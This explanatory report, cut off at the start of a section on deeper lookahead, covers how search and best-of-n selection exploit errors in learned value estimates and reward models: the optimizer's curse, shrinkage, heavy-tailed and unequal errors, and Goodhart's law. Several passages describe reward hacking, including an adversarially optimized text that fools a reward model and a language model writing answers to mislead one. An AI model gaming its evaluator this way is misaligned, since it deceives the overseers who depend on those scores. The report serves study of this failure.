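# How search and planning exploit errors in learned value estimates

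## How does a search use a learned evaluator?

In lookahead search, a program examines possible sequences of future actions before it commits to the next one. Chess and Go programs work this way, as do many robot controllers. Systems built on language models do a simple version of it when they write several answers to a question and keep one. There are usually far too many sequences to follow to the end, so the program stops partway, scores the situations it has reached with a trained function called a learned evaluator, and acts on the highest score.

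Those scores are estimates, and some are too high. An inflated score makes an option more likely to rank first, so a program that always chooses the highest-scoring option tends to choose ones that the evaluator overrates. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

### Values, reward models and verifiers

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance.

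The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

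A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. A sharp chess position can therefore have a high value under a grandmaster's policy and a low value under a beginner's. An action-value function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Nobody can compute these values exactly for anything larger than a toy problem, so engineers train a neural network to estimate them.

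Language models need a different sort of evaluator, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can compare two answers, though, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers turn such comparisons into a reward model. They take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it so that the answer people preferred tends to get the higher number. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions. A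 reward model's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The word "verifier" has two uses. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a paper on searching when checking takes substantial resources, a verifier gives the final verdict on whether an answer is correct, and the reward model is a noisy stand-in for it. A proof checker is a verifier in this sense. The word can also mean a trained network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book by Nathan Lambert, traces this use to the paper that introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The researchers trained a language model to predict, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether a solution would end in the right answer. They labeled each training solution by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through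 bad reasoning counted as correct. A trained verifier can be wrong about correctness just as a reward model can be wrong about what people prefer, and it belongs among the learned evaluators, unlike a proof checker.

An evaluator is meant to estimate the true value, which is the actual return for a value function, actual human preference for a reward model, and actual correctness for a trained verifier.

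### One decision, worked through

Suppose a warehouse robot is at a junction. It earns one point for each parcel it picks up, and γ is 0.9. It can turn left or right, and either turn leads to another junction with the same two options. The robot looks two moves ahead.

The search first expands a tree of possible action sequences, using a world model to predict the next state and reward for each action. In chess, the rules of the game determine these exactly, but a robot usually has to learn its world model. If the robot has two choices at each of two steps, the tree has four end points, called leaves, where the search stops. The robot's value function then estimates how much discounted reward it could still collect from each leaf.

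| Plan | First reward | Second reward | Estimate at the leaf | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.10 |
| Left, right | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 6 = 7.66 |
| Right, left | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 7 = 8.37 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 12 = 10.62 |

A program normally gets these results by working backwards from the leaves. At the left junction, turning left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, so the junction gets the higher value, 9. At the right junction, the two turns are worth 9.3 and 11.8, so that junction gets 11.8. At the start, going left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.10 and going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 11.8 = 10.62, so the robot turns right.

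The backup is the rule that carries scores up the tree. This search passes up the maximum, while others pass up an average. The robot carries out only the first move of its plan. After turning right, it observes where it is and searches again from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon control.

For a plan of d steps the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈV̂(s_d)

where r₁ to r_d are the rewards along the path, s_d is the state at its end, and V̂ is the learned estimate of value (the hat marks an estimate). If chance plays a part, the planner averages this quantity over the possible outcomes. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, use it to control simulated robots, with both the world model and the value function learned from experience.

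The depth d determines how much the search relies on the value function. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018) describes the two extremes for a robot handling objects in a crowded space. A planner with an infinite horizon ignores the value function, while one with a horizon of zero depends on it entirely. Practical systems fall in between, mostly because deeper searches take too much computation. In a game with 30 moves in every position, looking six moves ahead produces 729 million leaves.

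Large searches therefore leave most of the tree unbuilt. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, grows its tree one simulation at a time, returning more often to moves that have done well, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines MCTS with a neural network that has two outputs. The first is a policy, which limits the tree's breadth by steering simulations towards plausible moves. The second, as Murphy explains, is an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses this estimate as the score at a leaf when playing on to the end would take too long. In both AlphaZero and the warehouse robot, the search accounts for everything beyond a leaf with a single number from the evaluator.

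### Best-of-n, a search one step deep

In the simplest search, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The prompt is the state, and each complete answer is both an action and a leaf, so there is no tree to back values up through. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output, in which the language model generates options at random and a larger n makes it more likely that a strong one is among them. Best-of-n needs no further training and works with almost any language model.

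Best-of-n also needs no world model to predict where an action will lead, because the reward model scores finished answers. This makes evaluator error fairly easy to isolate. If the chosen answer is worse than another in the batch, the reward model ranked them wrongly.

An agent that works through a task in many turns, for instance by running commands in a terminal, can make such a selection at every turn. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose four or eight candidate actions and a second model pick one, and executed only that action. Accuracy on long terminal tasks rose by 5–10%. With two candidates, the results were very similar to those without selection. The conditions were favourable for selection because the selectors, which were off-the-shelf language models, were clearly stronger than the proposers.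 Working alone, the selectors solved about 82% and 88% of the benchmark's tasks, while the proposers solved 47% and 73%.

Bhandari and colleagues also connect the method to a classical result about policy improvement. If an agent knows the true action values of its current policy and takes the highest-valued action in every state, the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state. A weaker condition is enough for an improvement on average. The true values of the selected actions, averaged over the states the new policy visits, must be at least as high as the old policy's values in those states. Both conditions concern true values, so a selector can give its choices high scores and still meet neither condition.

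### Where a decision can go wrong

Suppose the robot's estimate of 12 should be 9 and everything else in the table is correct. The plan "right, right" is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 8.19, not 10.62, but the robot still turns right. If it notices the mistake at the next junction and turns left there, it gets 8.37. It could have got 9.10 by going left at the start. An overestimate does harm when it is large enough to make a worse plan score highest. An error of the same size on the plan "left, right" would have done no harm, because that plan scored lowest anyway.

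The world model and the search can also introduce errors. The model might predict parcels that are not there, and the search might miss the highest-scoring plan if it skips parts of the tree. Sikchi and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much return a d-step planner can lose compared with the best possible policy, with separate terms for errors in the evaluator, the model and the search. They measure the evaluator's error by its largest error at any state, so a single bad state can keep the limit high even if the average error is small. This report is about the evaluator's error, and the other two matter here mainly for how they interact with it.

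An evaluator tends to be less accurate on inputs unlike the states or answers it was trained on, because there it has to extrapolate. If the warehouse robot has rarely gone down the right-hand aisles, its estimate of 12 is based mostly on how much those aisles resemble others. A difference between the inputs an evaluator was trained on and the inputs it scores is called a distribution shift, and search can cause one by itself. In the system that Sikchi and colleagues built, the value function learns to evaluate one policy, but the planner chooses the actions and often prefers different ones from that policy. They warn that this mismatch can let errors accumulate and destabilise the value function's training.

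Reward models have the same weakness. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model reached 72.3% accuracy on prompts and answers like those in its training data. When the experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones, accuracy fell to 65.69%. That drop is modest, but the changes were random, whereas a search specifically selects answers with high scores. The survey also describes evidence that scores vary much more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This wider spread puts more unfamiliar inputs near the top, which is a problem for a method that keeps only the top score. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, and that a reward model must also be reliable in the regions that optimization leads to.

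If the search had never examined the plan "right, right", the robot would have turned left and collected 9.10, more than it could get after the thorough search. If the estimate of 12 had been correct, skipping that plan would have left the robot 1.52 points worse off. When the world model is accurate and the leaves have their true values, examining another plan can never make the choice worse. It can when the leaf values are only estimates, as happened here.

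## Why is the highest-scoring option usually overrated?

The warehouse robot took the worse turn because its value function estimated a leaf's value at 12 when it was really 9. A search tends to pick overrated options like this even when its value function is unbiased, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved this for any choice among uncertain estimates and gave the effect its name.

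### The proof

Let option i have true value μᵢ and estimate Vᵢ. The estimates are unbiased if each Vᵢ, averaged over all possible errors, equals μᵢ. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value. The decision maker picks k without knowing which option is m.

Since k has the highest estimate, V_k is at least V_m. Since m has the highest true value, μ_k is at most μ_m. Together these give

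V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m

The right side averages zero over the possible errors, because m is the same option whatever the errors are and its estimate is unbiased. The left side therefore averages at least zero, so the chosen option's expected true value is at most its expected estimate.

The highest-scoring option can be overrated on average, even when each option's estimate is right on average over all cases, because the errors help determine which option scores highest. An option's error is more often positive in the cases where it scores highest.

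*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average is zero only if the best option is certain to score highest. Any chance of a wrong pick makes the chooser disappointed on average. If several options tie for best, m stands for any one of them, and that one would have to score highest every time. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size, so it applies to the leaves of a search tree as well as to a batch of answers from a language model.

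### How large the overestimate gets

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, all truly worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler give figures for up to 10 options, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The table extends these figures to 1,000 options, using the known averages for the largest of n normal draws.

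| Options | Average overestimate, in standard deviations of the error | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The last column is an upper limit that also gives the growth rate for large n. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof of the limit. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest error can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of δ times each error. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, each exponential averages exp(δ²σ²/2), so the sum averages n times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the largest error averages at most (ln n)/δ + δσ²/2. This bound is tightest when δ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

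The true average approaches this limit slowly from below. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the next term in the formula, which is negative and accounts for most of the gap in the table.

Because the limit grows so slowly, a huge search doesn't produce a huge overestimate, at least when the errors are normally distributed. Going from 100 options to 10,000 doubles ln n but raises the limit by only 41%. For the six-move game search, with 729 million leaves, the limit is only 6.4 standard deviations. This result depends on very large errors being rare, as they are under a normal distribution. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) notes in *The best cause will disappoint you* that long-tailed errors would make the effect bigger.

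Options of equal value are a bad case, because even a perfect evaluator couldn't separate them. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, and found that disappointment falls as the gap Δ widens. They first reported a disappointment of 0.22 at a gap of 1, but a reader, Tim Nieman, found an error in the simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54. At a gap of 2, where the best option is chosen 92% of the time, the corrected figure is 0.21 instead of 0.05. Disappointment therefore falls considerably more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

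### A wrong expectation and a right choice

Disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. Regret is the best available true value minus the chosen option's true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in experiments, observes that regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimate. The robot's plan scored 10.62 but was worth 8.19, so its disappointment was 2.43. The best plan was worth 9.10, so the regret was 0.91. When three options are all worth zero, disappointment averages 0.85 and regret is always zero.

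Smith and Winkler's remedy for disappointment is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker knew beforehand. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that each estimate adds an independent normal error with variance σ². The distribution of true values is called the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value μ, given an estimate V, is proportional to

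exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another normal curve. Its centre, which is the best guess at the true value, is

m + α(V − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards the prior mean by multiplying its distance from that mean by α, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. In titotal's example, the charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. In 10,000 simulated choices among 30 such charities, the winner's raw estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. After shrinkage, it was as likely to be too low as too high.

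The formula doesn't need to include the number of options, even though the overestimate grows with that number. A shrunken estimate is already the average true value of an option given its score. Choosing an option by looking only at the scores adds no further information about its true value, so the average still holds for the winner. A larger search produces a higher winning score, and taking the same fraction off a higher score removes more.

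Suppose true values and errors both have a variance of 1 and the prior mean is zero. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and α is one half. With 100 options, the highest-scoring one has an average estimate of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 and an average true value of half that, about 1.77.

| Options | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best option |
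|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's estimate exceeds its true value by twice as much in the last row as in the first, but its true value also doubles. In this model, searching more therefore leads to a better choice, even though the estimate of its value is less accurate.

Shrinkage doesn't change the decision here either, because the same formula applies to every score and preserves their ranking. Picking the top raw score was the best possible use of the available information, and the only mistake was to expect 3.55 from it. Gelman (2026) makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse*, where he says that the naive estimate is too optimistic but the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. An engineer who only needs the robot to choose well could leave the scores uncorrected, but would need to correct them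 before using the winning score to decide whether the job is worth doing at all.

This conclusion depends on all options having the same prior and the same error variance. If some estimates are much noisier than others, shrinkage can reorder them, and choosing by the raw ranking then lowers the expected value of the choice as well as causing disappointment.

It also depends on the errors being unbiased, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment almost up to the maximum, then drops to zero. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data can match this curve arbitrarily closely on average. An optimizer using the line chooses the maximum treatment, for which the line predicts nearly the best possible outcome, but the actual outcome is zero.

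### Errors that options share

The figures so far assume that each option's error is independent of the others. Smith and Winkler expected errors to be positively correlated in practice, since estimates often rely on common inputs. For example, several plans for developing an oil field might all use the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the rest.

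For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the highest-scoring option is overrated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the highest-scoring option is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the average overestimate is zero.

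For normal errors, the reduction has a simple formula. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error can be written as

σ(√ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ)

where Z₀ is a draw that all the options share, Zᵢ is the option's own draw, and all the draws are independent. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this split to bound the maximum of correlated normal variables. The shared part averages zero whichever option wins, so selection acts only on the options' own parts, and the expected overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 2.51 to 1.25 standard deviations for 100 equally good options.

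Negative correlation between the errors increases the overestimate. With two options whose errors are always opposite, it rises from 0.56 to 0.80. In large sets, negative correlation can add little, because the √(2 ln n) limit holds however the errors depend on one another, and independent errors already come close to it.

A learned evaluator scores all the options with the same network, so similar options probably get similar errors. This helps when the search compares close variants of one plan, but it helps less when the options fall into groups, because an overestimate shared by one group favours that group over the others. If the robot's value function overrates all the right-hand aisles, the search can choose a route through them only because of that shared error.

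### Where the idea came from

An earlier version of this idea comes from auctions. When companies bid for an oil lease, each estimates how much oil is there, and the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described this problem, which economists call the winner's curse, in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding. In 1984, Harrison and March extended the idea to decisions in general in a paper on postdecision surprise, their term for the difference between the outcome a decision maker expected and the actual one. Smith and Winkler adopted that term and added the formal result and the Bayesian remedy.

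Gelman, writing in July 2026, recalled independently finding a similar result with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper on decision trees. In their tree, chance puts the decision maker in one of several situations, each with two options. Averaging the higher estimate from each situation overstates the value of the whole tree. Including more situations doesn't remove the error, because it is upward in all of them. The same bias affects Q-learning, which trains action-value functions using the maximum of its own estimates.

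### Where does the prior come from?

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts that the method may work very well for an organisation with long records of both its estimates and the measured results. But most charitable programmes have no such records, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected them. Smith argues that inventing a prior without these records replaces a hard problem with a formula whose inputs nobody has.

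A poor prior can leave most of the overestimate in place. In the example with 100 options, suppose the analyst believes true values have a standard deviation of 3 when it is really 1. The factor α becomes 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the corrected estimate of the winner's value is about 3.19, still far above the true value of 1.77.

One reply is to learn the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. If 100 estimates have a variance of 2, and repeated measurements show that errors account for 1, real differences account for the other 1. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to product experiments at Meta, where a company that launches the changes with the best results regularly overstates their benefits. The method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, which makes it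 less sensitive to a wrong prior. In simulations and on Meta's data, it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta runs many comparable experiments, which Christian Smith says charities lack.

Other corrections need no prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derives estimates of the winner's value that account for its selection and are equally likely to be too high or too low. A simpler method is to get two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, choose the winner with the first and estimate its value with the second. The second estimate played no part in the choice, so its errors still average zero for the winner. The drawback is that the choice uses only part of the evidence. Two neural networks trained on the same data would not qualify, because they are likely to share errors.

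The objection matters less for a learned evaluator when developers can easily find out true values. Developers of a game program can estimate α directly by having it play positions to the end and comparing the results with its scores. Checking a reward model against human preferences, however, takes new human judgements. If the errors are equally large for every option, a bad prior makes the forecast less accurate but doesn't change the choice, so the analyst who used 0.9 instead of 0.5 would still have picked the same option.

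## When does more search make the decision worse?

If the errors are independent and normal, with the same spread for every option, examining more options improves the choice, as in the earlier example with up to 1,000 options. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, because the winner's average true value grows only in proportion to √(ln n) when n, the number of options, is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that under such errors extra options never lower the expected true value of the one chosen, however the true values are distributed within a fixed range.

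Their paper also gives a condition for harm in best-of-n. Rank all the answers a language model might give to a prompt by their scores, and let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected true value of the winner among n answers is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's percentile, and it concentrates near the top as n grows. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. More answers can lower the winner's expected true value only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that answers with higher scores are worse on average than answers with slightly lower ones. An evaluator can be accurate overall and still have this fault in its top 1%, where it would barely affect a measure of average accuracy.

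### Errors of unequal size

Suppose the warehouse robot has one familiar route worth 1, which its evaluator scores exactly. It also considers m unfamiliar routes, all worth 0, whose scores have independent standard normal errors. The robot chooses wrongly if any unfamiliar route scores above 1. Each one scores below 1 with probability 0.841, so the chance of a wrong choice is 1 − 0.841ᵐ.

| Unfamiliar routes | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected true value of the choice |
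|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.03 |

Every score in this example is unbiased and every error is normally distributed. More search still makes the decision worse because the familiar route has no error to raise its score, while each extra unfamiliar route adds another chance of a large positive error. Bayesian shrinkage would correct this, but only if the robot knew which scores were noisy. The example is deliberately one-sided. If a few of the unfamiliar routes were worth 3, examining them could improve the decision despite the noise.

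The same thing happens to a program choosing from past records. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes one option that always gives a reward of 1/2 and several others that give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a poor option appears in the records only once, it has a 25% chance of showing a perfect average. The paper proves that for any number of records from 500 up, there are problems where picking the highest average yields an expected reward almost 0.3 below that of the best option, with rewards between 0 and 1. This holds even when the best option accounts for more than 90% of the records. A larger dataset doesn't help if the extra records are mostly about an option that is already well covered. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a dataset in which all but one of the records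 concern the best option.

For language models, the question is whether right or wrong answers get the more variable scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed the case where both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. Going from one answer to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which here means that μ_c is higher than μ_w. With a very large number of answers, the group with the wider spread wins whatever the means are. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The top score in each group is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), and setting the two equal gives an approximate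 turning point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the turning point is at about 7 answers. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the turning point is at about 3,000. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the decline.

Other combinations of means and spreads produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a fall followed by a rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four patterns for selection methods in general.

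Yano and colleagues also had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This suggests that results could often get worse as more answers are sampled, yet Gui and colleagues found few such declines in pools of 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task they looked at, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than the average answer. The two findings are compatible because many declines could begin well beyond 32 answers.

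Unequal noise can make the choice worse than a random one. Gui and colleagues proved that if errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the option's true value, then as the number of candidates grows, the expected true value of the highest-scoring option approaches the value at which the spread is widest. When the worst options have the noisiest scores, a large enough search picks one of the worst. In one of their simulations, adding candidates eventually lowered the true value of the chosen option, even though the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

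### Heavy-tailed errors

More search can also make the decision worse when errors are typically the same size for every option, if very large errors are not rare enough. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, studied a score that is the sum of the true value V and an independent error X. They modelled selection as keeping only the options that score at least t, and examined how the average V of those options changes as t rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) later published the theorems with full proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

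Strong selection gains nothing in the limit under three conditions. V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent errors. In other words, when two errors have a huge sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge. Finally, V must have a lighter tail than X by more than a linear factor, so that for some p greater than 1,

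tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0

The average V of the selected options then returns to the average V of all options.

Strong selection raises the average of V without limit if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0

Normal errors and bounded errors both meet this condition, however heavy the tail of V is. Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if the tail of V is heavier than theirs by the same margin as before, because the very high scores then come from V.

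A small example shows why the tail of the error distribution matters. Half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the errors in their scores follow one of three distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a scale of 1 in both directions, or a power law whose density at x falls as 1/x⁴. For each distribution, Bayes' rule gives the average true value of options with a given score.

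| Error | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Power law | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

If an option scores 10 and its true value is either 1 or 0, its error is either 9 or 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so the option is almost certainly worth 1. Under the power law, the two errors are nearly equally likely, so the score is little help in telling whether the option is worth 1 or 0. Exponential errors lie between the cases covered by the two theorems. Gui and colleagues proved the general version for true values within a fixed range. In their result, strong selection brings the true value to the maximum, a plateau or the overall average, depending on the error's tail.

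In the bottom row, a search that finds higher scores makes worse choices, but on average they are never worse than random ones. This is because the error is independent of V. For any given error, a score above t requires V to be above some level, which can't lower the average of V. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one reader objected that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. They too found that the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal determines which one occurs.

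The decline can appear only after a search has considered many candidates. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student-t distributions, which have lighter tails at higher degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value began to fall within that range. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test with a few hundred candidates therefore can't show that a larger search is safe.

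Heavy tails are probably not the main problem with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the declines seen in other experiments arise because the errors depend on the true value. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get no error. Each option's score is still right on average, but nearly all of the extreme scores come from the mediocre group. The paper says the average true value approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, because very high scores favour the better options within the mediocre group. Either way, very strong selection yields mediocre options. If every option's error came from the same normal distribution, the average true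 value would rise without limit, so removing the error from the best options makes strong selection worse.

### Scores that stop tracking value

The reader comments also raise a deeper objection, that real errors don't behave like independent noise. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of mannequins. Evaluators fail similarly when a search reaches cases outside their training data.

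Suppose a robot's evaluator was trained on speeds from 0 to 1, and the true value of driving at speed x is x − 0.1x². If the evaluator learns the rule "value equals speed", it is never off by more than 0.1 over that range. A search that can consider speeds up to 5 picks 5. The rule predicts a value of 5 and the true value is only 2.5, but 5 is still the best possible speed. A search that can consider speeds up to 12 picks 12, which has a true value of −2.4.

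This example contains no noise. The evaluator makes the same mistake every time, so averaging repeated scores would not help. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the learned rule is too simple outside the range where it was fitted. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where even a rule that is correct for the observed range fails beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares the difference between noise and this kind of failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It recommends Bayesian methods for noise and warns that a sharp change outside the familiar range is harder to anticipate.

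### Inputs that fool the evaluator

A search can also find inputs that score highly only because of a flaw in the evaluator. Best-of-n can pick such an input only if the language model generates it, but a method that optimizes the text directly doesn't have this limit. Kwa and colleagues used such a method to build a text that the reward model Starling 7B scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. The language model they were testing would generate that text with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so no realistic number of samples would include it. The risk of choosing a falsely high-scoring input therefore depends on which inputs a search can reach as well as how many it examines.

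### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about statistical regularities in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four types, and most of the failures above fit one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | What it requires | Example |
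|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a high error | Selection | The robot picks an unfamiliar route with a lucky score |
| Extremal | Selection leads to a region where the learned relationship fails | Selection | The robot picks a speed of 12 |
| Causal | An action breaks the link between score and value | An intervention | The robot turns on a light that normally marks waiting parcels |
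| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the score for its own goals | A second agent | A language model writes answers designed to mislead the reward model |

The regressional and extremal types are statistical effects that can occur even when a program only picks from a list. Unequal noise and heavy tails are both regressional, though Manheim and Garrabrant's model of that type uses normal noise with the same variance for every option. Under that model, selection still raises the true value. Thomas and Kwa also describe their result as regressional, and they say in the comments that extremal failures probably matter more overall.

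The causal type requires someone or something to change the world. The robot might set the measure directly, as with the light, change a step that connects the goal to the measure, or change a common cause of both. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills can raise scores on two tests while making each a worse predictor of the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the causal type to language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this should look much like regressional error in its experiments. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, choosing the longest of several finished answers is still selection, whereas padding an answer would be an intervention.

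The adversarial type requires a second agent with its own goals. Text found by direct optimization doesn't qualify because the optimizer only maximizes the score it was given, although engineers often call such inputs adversarial. The 2022 paper describes the language models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and notes that its results might not hold for models that could.

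## What happens to the error as lookahead gets deeper?

A deeper search relies less on the learned evaluator, but it also reaches many more leaves, so it has more errors to choose from. The first effect is the usual argument for depth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for instance, describes each extra level of search as shrinking the evaluator's error by a factor of γ, the discount factor.

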